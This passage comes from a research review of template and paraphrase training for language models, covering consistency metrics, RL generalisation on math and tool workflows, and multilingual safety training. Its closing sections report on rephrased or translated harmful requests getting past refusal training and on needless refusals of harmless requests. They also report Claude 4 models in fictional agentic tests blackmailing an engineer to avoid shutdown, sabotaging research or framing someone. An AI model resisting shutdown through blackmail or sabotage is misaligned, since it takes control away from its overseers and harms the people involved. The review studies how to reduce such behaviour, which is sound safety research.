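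$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the three versions of question $i$. An increase of 1 means that the average standard deviation has halved. Unlike the standard deviations in the PAFT table, XParaCon compares answers to the same question. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning.

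| Model | General knowledge, accuracy (%) | General knowledge, XParaCon | Mathematics, accuracy (%) | Mathematics, XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 2.19 → 2.63 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 2.66 → 2.85 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 2.85 → 2.92 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.49 → 4.86 |

On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. Llama's increase in XParaCon corresponds to a fall in the average standard deviation from about 0.22 to 0.16. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while the opposite happened with Mistral.

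Like LiMem, XParaCon has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. Before fine-tuning, Mistral had a higher XParaCon in mathematics than Llama even though it answered less than half as many questions correctly.

Llama's improvement also comes partly from how Choi chose the questions. The original Llama answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would probably make it look more consistent on them. Choi compares the fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, which doesn't separate the effect of the paraphrase check from that of extra training on similar questions. The smaller gains for Mistral and Qwen on general knowledge are better evidence that the method transfers, because Choi didn't choose the questions based on those models' answers.

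### Merging gradients from different wordings

Sadrieh instead studied how training combines the updates from different wordings. A gradient measures, for each parameter, how the loss would change if the parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinary training averages the gradients from all the prompts in a batch.

In Llama 3.2 1B, 57% of the parameters had gradients with opposite signs for at least two wordings. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 63% of the trained parameters did. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

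The conflict is milder than it sounds, since five wordings would disagree on 94% of parameters if the signs were random. The gradients as a whole also pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Some cancellation is useful, because averaging is supposed to remove the quirks of individual prompts.

For each parameter, gradient merging averages only the gradients whose sign matches that of their sum. Suppose that three wordings of an example give gradients of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3 for one parameter. Their sum is positive, so merging averages 0.6 and 0.3 to get 0.45. The average of all three is 0.2, so merging moves the parameter more than twice as far as plain averaging would.

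This vote weights gradients by size, so the largest one can outweigh the majority. With gradients of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.3, the total is 0.1 and the merged gradient is 0.6, even though two of the three wordings produce negative gradients. Ordinary averaging would give about 0.03.

Sadrieh tested two versions. Before the vote, Prompt-TIES sets the smallest 20% of each wording's gradients to zero. Prompt-DARE drops a random 20% and scales up the rest. Both need a separate gradient for every wording, which takes more memory than ordinary training.

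### Comparing the methods

Sadrieh fine-tuned the four models on 48 datasets and tested them on eleven others, which had different types of task and their own wordings. The comparison includes a consistency loss and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss makes a model's hidden states more alike for two wordings of the same example and less alike for different examples.

The first number in each table cell is the average score, which measures how closely the output matches the reference answer, with 100 for a perfect match. The second is the variance of the score between wordings of the same example, with a perfect match counted as 1 instead of 100. The variance excludes examples that the model failed in every wording. An example that a model gets right in six wordings out of seven has a variance of about 0.12. The first row averages three training runs, each with a different wording.

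| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 48.2 / 0.128 | 63.4 / 0.036 | 51.7 / 0.136 | 53.6 / 0.032 |
| Several wordings, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| Consistency loss | 52.1 / 0.124 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| Contrastive loss | 51.0 / 0.119 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
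| Gradient merging (Prompt-TIES) | 50.0 / 0.067 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 55.0 / 0.034 |

Training on several wordings raised the average score of every model by 2 to 6 points. The variance fell by only 9% to 14% in three models and did not fall in Qwen 8B. The models therefore answered more questions correctly but still often changed their answers when the wording changed. Training on several wordings also took more steps because it used each example several times, but in early tests Sadrieh found no benefit from longer training.

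The way the wordings were arranged into batches also mattered. Shuffling all the prompts gave the best average score of any method on three of the four models. Putting every wording of an example in the same batch usually did worse, possibly because each batch then contained fewer different examples. Using one wording per batch, much as Wei and colleagues did, was best only for Llama 1B, with an average of 54.0.

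Gradient merging cut the variance by 41% in Llama 1B and 55% in Qwen 0.6B compared with shuffled wordings, but lowered the average score by 2.2 and 0.7 points, respectively. It helped Llama 8B much less and Qwen 8B not at all. Sadrieh suspects this is because of LoRA, since the parameters it adds may not align well enough for a vote on each one. But only the larger models used LoRA, so their size could also be the reason.

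The improvement in the small models also depends on how Sadrieh scored the answers. The variance in the table includes examples for which the best output only partly matched the reference. Among examples where at least one wording produced a perfect match, merging reduced the variance by 21% in Llama 1B and 40% in Qwen 0.6B. When the models only had to rank the possible answers, the reductions were 8% and 2%. Sadrieh argues that ranking hides differences that users would see in generated text. That is fair, but the smaller reductions suggest that merging did less to stabilise the models' underlying preferences.

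Sadrieh picked the six COPA examples on which Llama 1B's answers varied most after training on shuffled wordings. With seven wordings each, that model got 20 of 42 answers right, and the merged version, trained with Prompt-TIES, got 29. The merged version gave the same answer in every wording for four of the six examples, but one of those answers was wrong. It said that a couple who got engaged then took some time apart, whereas the other model correctly chose wedding planning in three of the seven wordings. Choosing examples this way favors merging somewhat, because almost any other model would probably vary less on them.

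The consistency loss gave the lowest variance for Llama 8B but the highest of any method for both Qwen models. In the Llama models, it made the output probabilities more alike on the training tasks and wordings, but not on new ones. Sun and colleagues had more success with a similar penalty, but they trained only a few vectors added to models that were already instruction-tuned.

The contrastive loss strongly separated the hidden states at the end of the answer, where Sadrieh applied it, but had much less effect at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to answer. Sadrieh then applied the loss at the end of the prompt in the two small models. The hidden states separated as intended, but the average score fell by 0.4 points in Llama 1B and 4.4 points in Qwen 0.6B, and the variance did not improve. Similar hidden states were associated with better scores across the methods, but using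 the loss to produce them did not help.

### How many wordings are enough

Sadrieh also varied the number of wordings per dataset for the two small models. The table again gives the average score and the variance. "Familiar tasks" means new examples from the training datasets, in wordings that were in the training data of the runs with the most templates per dataset.

| Wordings per dataset | Llama 1B, new tasks | Llama 1B, familiar tasks | Qwen 0.6B, new tasks | Qwen 0.6B, familiar tasks |
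|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 / 0.149 | 58.1 / 0.066 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 62.2 / 0.070 |
| 2 | 52.7 / 0.127 | 66.1 / 0.052 | 53.2 / 0.130 | 65.9 / 0.053 |
| 3 | 49.1 / 0.120 | 67.8 / 0.043 | 53.8 / 0.125 | 67.7 / 0.045 |
| 5.3 on average | 52.2 / 0.114 | 70.5 / 0.027 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 69.8 / 0.033 |
| 6.3 on average | 54.1 / 0.114 | 69.9 / 0.029 | 54.9 / 0.119 | 70.2 / 0.033 |

On familiar tasks, training on five or six wordings more than halved the variance, and most of the gain in average score came from the second and third. But each added wording was also one of the test wordings, so this test partly measures practice. On new tasks with new wordings, the variance fell by only 24% in Llama and 11% in Qwen. After multi-template training, a model is thus fairly consistent across the wordings it was trained on, but much less consistent across others.

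Wei and colleagues tested larger numbers of prompts on single tasks. About ten good prompts were usually enough for strong results, and adding more, up to 400, brought only small gains. However, they measured how much results varied between prompts, so ten may not be enough to keep the answers to individual questions stable.

Choosing one good wording is a poor substitute for using several. Sadrieh trained the small models on the single wording of each dataset that had scored best in an earlier run, and separately on the one that had scored worst. For Qwen 0.6B, the worst wordings led to a higher average score on new tasks (54.1) than the best ones (53.2). For Llama 1B, the best wordings gave 44.9, lower than the 48.1 from using the first wording on the list. The best wording was the same for both models in only about 30% of the datasets, so a choice that works for one model may not work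 for another.

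## Mathematics templates and structurally new problems

*OMEGA* tests models on mathematics problems that differ from the training problems in structure, not just wording. "Exploratory" problems need more steps, "compositional" problems combine two trained skills, and in "transformative" problems the trained method stops working. Margaret Boden's typology of creativity inspired this division. The team wrote 40 problem generators in six areas (arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles). The table gives an example of each type, with answers in brackets.

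| Test | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instances (exploratory) | Find the greatest common divisor of 1290 and 64715 (215) | The same question about numbers with 15 to 20 digits |
| Two skills combined (compositional) | Find the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961 (329). Separately, find the real roots of $-36x^3 + 272x^2 - 412x - 240$ (3, 5 and $-4/9$) | Find the greatest common divisor of $x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1$ and $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$ ($x^2 + 1$) |
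| New method (transformative) | Count the five-letter words that use at most three Cs, two As and two Ts (130) | Count the words of length $n$ that use at most $n-1$ each of C, A and B ($3^n - 3$) |

Euclid's method is enough for the first pair. It divides the larger number by the smaller and repeats with the remainder. Here 64715 = 50 × 1290 + 215 and 1290 = 6 × 215, so the greatest common divisor is 215. Longer numbers take more divisions.

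The polynomials in the second pair factorise as $(x^3 - 1)(x^2 + 1)$ and $(x^2 - 4)(x^2 + 1)$, which share the factor $x^2 + 1$.

The usual approach to the third training problem is to count the words with three, two and one Cs separately, which gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. When $n$ is unspecified, the number of cases grows with $n$, so it is much easier to start with all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that repeat one letter $n$ times.

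For each setting, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 1,000 problems from the two easiest levels, or 500 per skill when the setting involved two skills. There were 100 test problems at the trained levels and 100 at the next level up, but only 20 to 50 for each combination or new method. A 10-point change on a combination or new-method test may come from as few as two problems.

### Harder problems of the same kind

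RL worked best on logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. Accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points on new puzzles at the trained levels and 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, it started below 15% and rose by 31 points at the trained levels and 8 points on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model with extra mathematical training, gained an average of 51 points at the trained levels and 24 points on harder problems.

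RL improved the model on both familiar and harder problems. *OMEGA* reports that this narrowed the gap between them, but the gains were larger on the familiar problems, so the gap must have widened.

Accuracy on common divisor problems barely improved. After training on levels 1 and 2, accuracy on level 3 rose from 6% to 10%, which could easily be chance with 100 problems. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 at 3%, the same as before any training.

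Level 5 involves numbers of 25 digits or more. Euclid's method takes about 50 divisions on average for 25-digit numbers, compared with about 11 for five-digit numbers. If a model got each division right 93% of the time, it would solve about 45% of the five-digit problems and 3% of the 25-digit ones. Accuracy per division probably falls as the numbers get longer, which would lower the second figure further. A model could therefore fail at level 5 even if it had learned the method. Letting a computer do the divisions, as Długosz and colleagues did for phi-2, would help to show whether a model fails because it hasn't learned the method or because it makes mistakes in division.

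### Combining two trained skills

After training on two skills in separate problems, the model often scored above 69% on each. On problems that needed both, it typically gained about 6 points or less, and it gained nothing on those combining common divisors and polynomial roots.

The combined problems may be hard partly because they need more than the two trained skills. In the table's example, the only real root of the first polynomial is 1, and those of the second are 2 and −2. A model that found these roots correctly could still answer that the polynomials have no common factor, because the factor they share, $x^2 + 1$, has no real roots. To get the right answer, it has to factorise further or extend Euclid's method to polynomials.

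In another setting, the model practised rotating polygons and calculating how often a pattern appears in random words. The test included problems such as counting the rectangles inside a regular 12-sided polygon. RL raised accuracy on rotations from 13% to roughly 83%, but on patterns only from 6% to 22%. If a combined problem used each skill once and errors were independent, accuracy on the combination would be about 18%. The model scored 20%, up from 5%, so the weaker skill may explain most of the failures.

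*OMEGA* also uses the rectangle question as an example of a harder instance, for a model trained on the same question about an octagon. The same problem can therefore count as a new combination or just a bigger version of an old one, depending on what the model was trained on.

The team also tested whether the choice of skills mattered. When they replaced both rotations and patterns in the training with common divisors and linear equations, accuracy on the combined problems fell from 5% to 2%. Replacing only one of the two skills gave 7% or 10%. On problems combining matrices with probability, accuracy rose from 30% to 38% after relevant training and fell to 12% after training on common divisors and linear equations. Relevant training seems to help, although the eight-point gain represents at most four problems.

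### When the trained method is the wrong one

The third test had the worst results. Accuracy after RL was often 0%, and the only notable gain was 10 points on a set of circle problems. The team read the model's solutions to these problems and found that it was still using the trained method, which happened to work on the simpler ones.

RL on matrix rank problems made the model worse at structurally new ones. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing any that can be built from the others. The model trained on matrices with no obvious pattern, for which the standard method is to subtract multiples of rows from each other until the redundant ones become zero. In one test problem, the matrix is a chequerboard of ones and zeros of any size. Its rows alternate between 1, 0, 1, 0… and 0, 1, 0, 1…, so the rank is always 2. Training raised the model's accuracy on ordinary matrices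 by 56 points but lowered its accuracy on the test problems by 30 points, from 70%.

The team suggest that RL reinforced the familiar method at the expense of alternatives. This explanation fits the result, which resembles what happened with renamed commands in Sokoban, where training destroyed an ability the model already had. The evidence comes from only one setting with few test problems, but most of the other settings started below 20% and had little room to fall, so similar damage there would have been hard to detect.

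Some of the problems don't need a new method. In one, the task is to count the paths across a 10-by-10 grid that move only right or up and pass through the single gap in a wall. Noticing the wall gives the answer, 10, almost at once. But the routine method for any such grid, which is to add up the number of paths to each square, also gives 10 after at most 100 small sums. A model could therefore fail this problem because of a slip in a long calculation.

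### The leading models of early 2025

*OMEGA* also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without any further training. All four did very well on the easiest levels, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems got harder. One of the hardest problems is to count the ways to put 14 letters, some identical, into five boxes of fixed sizes. *OMEGA* estimates that a written solution would take about 21,000 tokens, well within the models' limits, yet accuracy on problems at this level was zero even with 32 attempts. In about 38% of the wrong responses on the easiest level, the model had reached the right answer and then changed it.

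These scores are out of date. Leading AI systems have since proved major open theorems, and the RL results don't show a limit on what those systems can do either. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems from one or two templates shows what narrow practice teaches, but it is a poor guide to much larger systems trained on a huge variety of problems.

### Training on combinations

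Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suggest that the results on combined skills were weak because the training never rewarded combining anything. They tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated neighbours, turning "aab" into "ab". Another puts brackets around every letter. Applying them to "aab" in that order gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

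The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", which gave no clue to what they did. The team first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions for single functions, leaving the definitions out of the prompts so that the model had to memorise them. They then trained it with RL on single functions, pairs, or a mixture of the two. The test used different functions from those in RL.

RL on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. RL that included pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never trained on chains that long. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs, without RL, helped very little with these longer chains.

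Without RL on pairs, the model's errors usually came from ignoring one of the functions or misreading how they fit together. After RL on pairs, it never ignored a function, and its most common error was a mistake in carrying out a single function.

To test whether RL only made the model more likely to produce solutions it would have found with enough attempts, Yuan and colleagues gave the models about 1,000 attempts at each problem. On chains of five, the RL model's lead over the model without RL grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points, so extra attempts did not let the model without RL catch up.

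The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned only the basics of Countdown and of the string functions solved 17% of three-number puzzles. This rose to 20% after RL on single functions alone, and to 35% after RL on both single functions and pairs of functions. A model that had the same RL but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

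These results are consistent with *OMEGA*. In the string problems, the prompt states which functions to apply and in what order. In *OMEGA*, the model has to work out which skills a problem needs and how to combine them, and the training problems give it no practice at this.

Other experiments support the idea that combinations need to be in the training data. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. For example, starting from [1, 2, 3], a model might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3] (positions count from 0). Training on single operations helped little with sequences, while training on sequences generally helped with both.

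He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors accumulate over a sequence, and a sequence produces intermediate lists unlike those in single-operation training. A third possible reason is that the comparison was uneven. Both groups had the same number of training steps, but each sequence contains several operations, so the models trained on sequences were trained on more operations.

Including combinations in RL is not always enough, because a model learns nothing from RL on problems it always gets wrong. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five algebra problems did not improve the model, even though it could solve the individual parts. RL worked well once the earlier SFT had included chains of two. The paper describes its results as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues, but they started with pairs, some of which their model could probably already solve.

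*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found the same dependence on early success with chains of four string functions. With RL alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. After a warm-up with SFT on combinations of functions, RL raised accuracy from about 40% to about 50% with the full set of functions, and from 48% to 61% with only the functions that keep a string the same length.

The approach also works on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first supplied a number in the second. On a test with chains of three problems, a four-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training on these pairs, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% and 58.5%, respectively. As with the string functions, though, the problems already specify how their parts connect.

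Even when a model generalises to new structures, some remain harder than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. The models could then solve problems with more numbers than those in training, and problems that needed new arrangements of operations. They learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

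### From invented families to real questions

Kabra and colleagues found that RL on questions about invented worlds improved answers to questions about the real world. One such real-world question might be which other towns merged into the district that a Japanese electronics chain is named after. The model has to use articles supplied in the prompt to identify the district and then find its history.

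Much of the difference from *OMEGA* comes from the training data. Each generator supplied 10,000 training questions, ten times as many as an *OMEGA* setting, and nearly all of them required several steps. Questions about the invented societies could require one to nine linked facts, while the real questions required two to six. The real questions had new wording and subject matter, but their chains of facts were no longer than those in training. The improvement is therefore evidence about how the models handle rewording and new content more than new structure.

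The team also tested the models on questions that were harder than those in training and were about new invented worlds. Accuracy improved on these too, which is better evidence that the models learned to build longer chains.

Arithmetic word problems helped too, although they look nothing like the real questions. The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each combine two facts. The F1 score measures how closely an answer overlaps with the reference answer, and a perfect match scores 100. In the third column, RL rewarded the model only for putting its answer between the right tags.

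| Model | Before RL | RL on answer format only | RL on arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 38 | 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | 64 | 67 |

Kabra and colleagues conclude that learning the format did not help these two models, so the gains must come from better reasoning. This is convincing for the smaller model, but format training alone raised the larger model's score by 5 points, compared with 7 or 8 from arithmetic training. Some of the larger model's apparent transfer may therefore come from better formatting, though the exact share is uncertain because the scores have standard errors of about 2 points. With an older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, format training alone raised the score from 2 to 43.

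The reasoning itself seemed to improve. Some of the real questions come with reference answers for each intermediate step, and more of these answers appeared in the models' reasoning as training went on, even though the reward depended only on the final answer. Still, where real questions were available for training, RL on them worked better than RL on invented ones.

### Workflows with more and less coverage

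The experiments so far compare training data with and without combinations. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) sort test problems by how closely they resemble the training templates. Their models carry out workflows by calling software tools in a prescribed order. In one workflow, a tool returns a list of numbers, the model sends the even ones to a second tool and the odd ones to a third, and a fourth tool combines the results.

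Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained with RL on 300 examples from 15 simplified templates, each needing three to seven tool calls. Half the reward depended on following the procedure, a quarter on the final answer, and a quarter on how closely the sequence of calls matched a reference. The model therefore got credit for partly correct work, unlike the models in *OMEGA*, whose reward didn't check the steps. The test had 12 workflows, some needing as many as 50 calls.

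| Coverage by the training templates | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Average tool calls before | Average tool calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: training included a simpler version | 30.0 | 73.3 | 36.5 | 8.4 |
| Overlapping: familiar parts in a new arrangement | 4.2 | 49.5 | 64.0 | 10.0 |
| None: no matching structure in training | 13.3 | 46.7 | 10.5 | 4.9 |

Accuracy was highest with direct coverage both before and after training. It rose by 43 points with direct coverage, 45 with overlapping coverage and 33 with none. The effect of coverage was evidently smaller than the differences in final accuracy.

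Much of the improvement may come from a general change in behaviour. Before training, the model often kept calling tools without making progress, and afterwards it made far fewer calls in all three groups. Learning to stop making unproductive calls would help with any workflow, familiar or not.

Elkoussy and Perez consider the gain without coverage their strongest evidence that the model learned a transferable skill. But each workflow had 30 test runs, and the published percentages after training fit only if four workflows had direct coverage, seven had overlapping coverage and one had none. The 46.7% would therefore be 14 correct runs out of 30 on a single workflow. As with the 50 instances of each GSM-Symbolic template, repeated runs provide little evidence of how the model would do on other uncovered workflows.

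A smaller test adds some support. Training raised accuracy from 4.8% to 67.5% on the trained templates with new values, from 23.1% to 61.5% when the tools had unfamiliar names, and from 7.7% to 46.2% on two patterns held out of training. After training, the model scored 6 points lower with renamed tools than on the familiar templates and 21 points lower on new patterns, though these two tests had only 39 problems each. On the full set of workflows, accuracy stayed at 0% for the one that combined nested loops with branching.

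## Safety training built from templates

Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests and to behave well when acting on a user's behalf. Much of this training data also follows fixed patterns, so a model might refuse every request that fits a familiar template but comply when someone rewords the request. Rephrased requests have got past refusal training before. A safety test built from the same templates would miss this problem. A model might also refuse harmless requests because they resemble its training prompts.

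### Harmful and harmless requests from one template

Most safety data is in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used templates to extend it to other languages. A language model put slots in place of the few words that made each request harmful, then translated the resulting template and wrote two paraphrases of it in each language. It filled the slots in each of the three versions up to five times, giving up to 15 harmful prompts per request in each language. Further prompts named local groups, institutions or events. A second model checked the results of each stage.

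The team also filled the same templates with harmless values. For example, a request for a leaflet supporting {GROUP} is harmless if the group is a gardening club and harmful if it is a terrorist organisation. If every instance of a template were paired with a refusal, a model could learn to ignore the slot, much as the Sokoban models ignored a rule that never changed. With the harmless versions included, the correct response depends on what fills the slot. Almost all the short requests in the original safety data were paired with refusals, so a model could also have learned to refuse requests because they were short. The team added about 25,000 short harmless requests to prevent this.

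The training set has almost 1.5 million prompts in 44 languages, all of them versions of 2,000 requests from a public collection called WildGuardMix. The team kept another 500 requests for testing, along with every translation and paraphrase of them. They also tested on 200 requests from a second collection, HarmBench, in 60 languages. None of the test templates were used in training.

Safety experts who spoke the languages checked a sample of the labels. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals that count as mistakes in this study may be reasonable.

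### The effect of a paraphrase

Before training anything, Neuwinger and colleagues tested seven released models. The table shows how often each gave an unsafe answer to the harmful WildGuardMix prompts, as judged by another model. The last column gives the difference between paraphrases and main templates on HarmBench, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Main template (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Difference (points) | Difference on HarmBench (points) |
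|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 6.1 | +0.98 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.5 | 3.6 | +1.11 | −0.55 |
| Apertus 8B | 9.3 | 10.9 | +1.57 | −1.91 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.3 | 11.2 | +1.89 | −0.61 |
| Apertus 70B | 11.7 | 15.4 | +3.69 | −3.10 |

Every model failed more often on paraphrased WildGuardMix prompts, giving between 6 and 369 more unsafe answers per 10,000 harmful prompts. These increases of less than 4 points are much smaller than the drops of 30 points or more in some other cases. But relative to their starting rates, Gemma's failures rose by more than 40% and Apertus 70B's by almost a third.

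The effect did not appear on HarmBench. The team thinks this is probably because HarmBench requests are single direct sentences, which a paraphrase mostly restates, while WildGuardMix requests are long and adversarial, so a paraphrase changes more. Neither result measures a generalisation gap, because the models had not been fine-tuned on the main templates, so both wordings being compared were new to them.

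The values in the slots also affected whether models answered safely. Apertus 70B gave at least one unsafe answer on 25.8% of the WildGuardMix templates, but testing only the first instance of each would have found failures on 14.4%. Safety in English was also a poor predictor of safety in other languages. Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original HarmBench requests but failed on 13.7% of the translated prompts, while Llama's failure rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% on the translated prompts.

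### What training on the templates changed

Neuwinger and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the models on refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, mixed with a larger amount of general instruction data. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. For Apertus, 91% of the answer pairs trained the model to prefer a helpful answer to a needless refusal.

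Each cell in the table gives the percentage before training, after SFT and after DPO. "Matched harmless prompts" are harmless versions of the HarmBench templates. OR-Bench is a separate set of prompts that look suspicious but are meant to be harmless.

| Model | Unsafe answers, WildGuardMix | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Refusals, matched harmless prompts | Refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
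| Apertus 8B | 10.5 → 2.3 → 0.5 | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.7 → 2.1 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 83.2 → 45.6 → 38.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 15.1 → 1.5 → 0.8 | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5 → 0.7 → 0.8 | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 |

By the end of training, all four models gave fewer unsafe answers to requests they had not trained on. The improvement also carried over to 16 languages absent from the safety data. Llama's rate of unsafe answers in those languages fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, nearly the same drop as in the languages it had trained on.

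These tests came from the same process as the training data. On Aya red-teaming, a separately built multilingual safety test, SFT alone made little difference. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 1.1% for the older Apertus model and from 2.1% to 2.6% for Olmo, and fell from 0.8% to 0.6% for Llama. After DPO, all four models had rates of 0.5% or less, lower than at the start. The starting rates left little room for improvement, so these results are weak evidence for or against transfer to prompts built differently.

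The effect on harmless requests varied by model. After training, both Apertus models refused fewer of them, but Olmo refused about seven times as many of the matched prompts. Llama refused about as many matched prompts as before, while its refusals on OR-Bench rose by 20 points. Many of those extra refusals may be correct, because the team judged about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts to be harmful, so the increase may not show a failure to generalise beyond the templates.

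Training also lowered scores on GSM8K, a math benchmark, by 7 to 16 points. The team thinks the quality of the general instruction data may be partly responsible. Because every training run included the paraphrases, the study can't show how much they contributed.

### Training on near-copies of a safety test

Changing the situation can matter more than changing the wording. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent.

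Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas where the models could use software tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

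The team first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. They measured how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
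| Near-copies, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation removed only a third of the misbehaviour. For the third row, the team generated the responses with added instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. In these responses, the model more often explained why it was declining to misbehave. This resembles the benefit of written reasoning in Sokoban and the card game, although here the reasoning was an explanation in the answer rather than hidden working.

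In the advice chats, by contrast, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, for instance on how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Training on these chats matched the results of training on the largest set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

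Training on near-copies of a test can make the test less useful as a warning, because the model passes it without behaving much better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such near-copies and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies. The two models also differed in other ways, so the near-copies may not explain the whole gap.

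### Reasons, better answers and varied situations

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. The content of the answers clearly matters, since better answers to similar scenarios cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3%. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, so moving to a different kind of scenario achieved very little by itself. But rewriting can improve an answer in many ways besides adding reasons, so it is harder to say that the reasons were responsible.

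*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that training on the reason for a behaviour also improved generalisation in toy models. In the same paper, later SFT on harmless data could erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's capabilities intact, so a good result straight after safety training may not last.

Training text can improve a model's behavior in a tested situation without containing examples of that situation. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through later RL.

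The team tested varied situations more directly by changing the chats used for RL. They added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, behaviour on the agent tests improved slightly but significantly faster. This is the closest of Anthropic's experiments to a test of prompt diversity, and it had a much smaller effect than improving the answers did. All these results come from one company's models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and the tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct.

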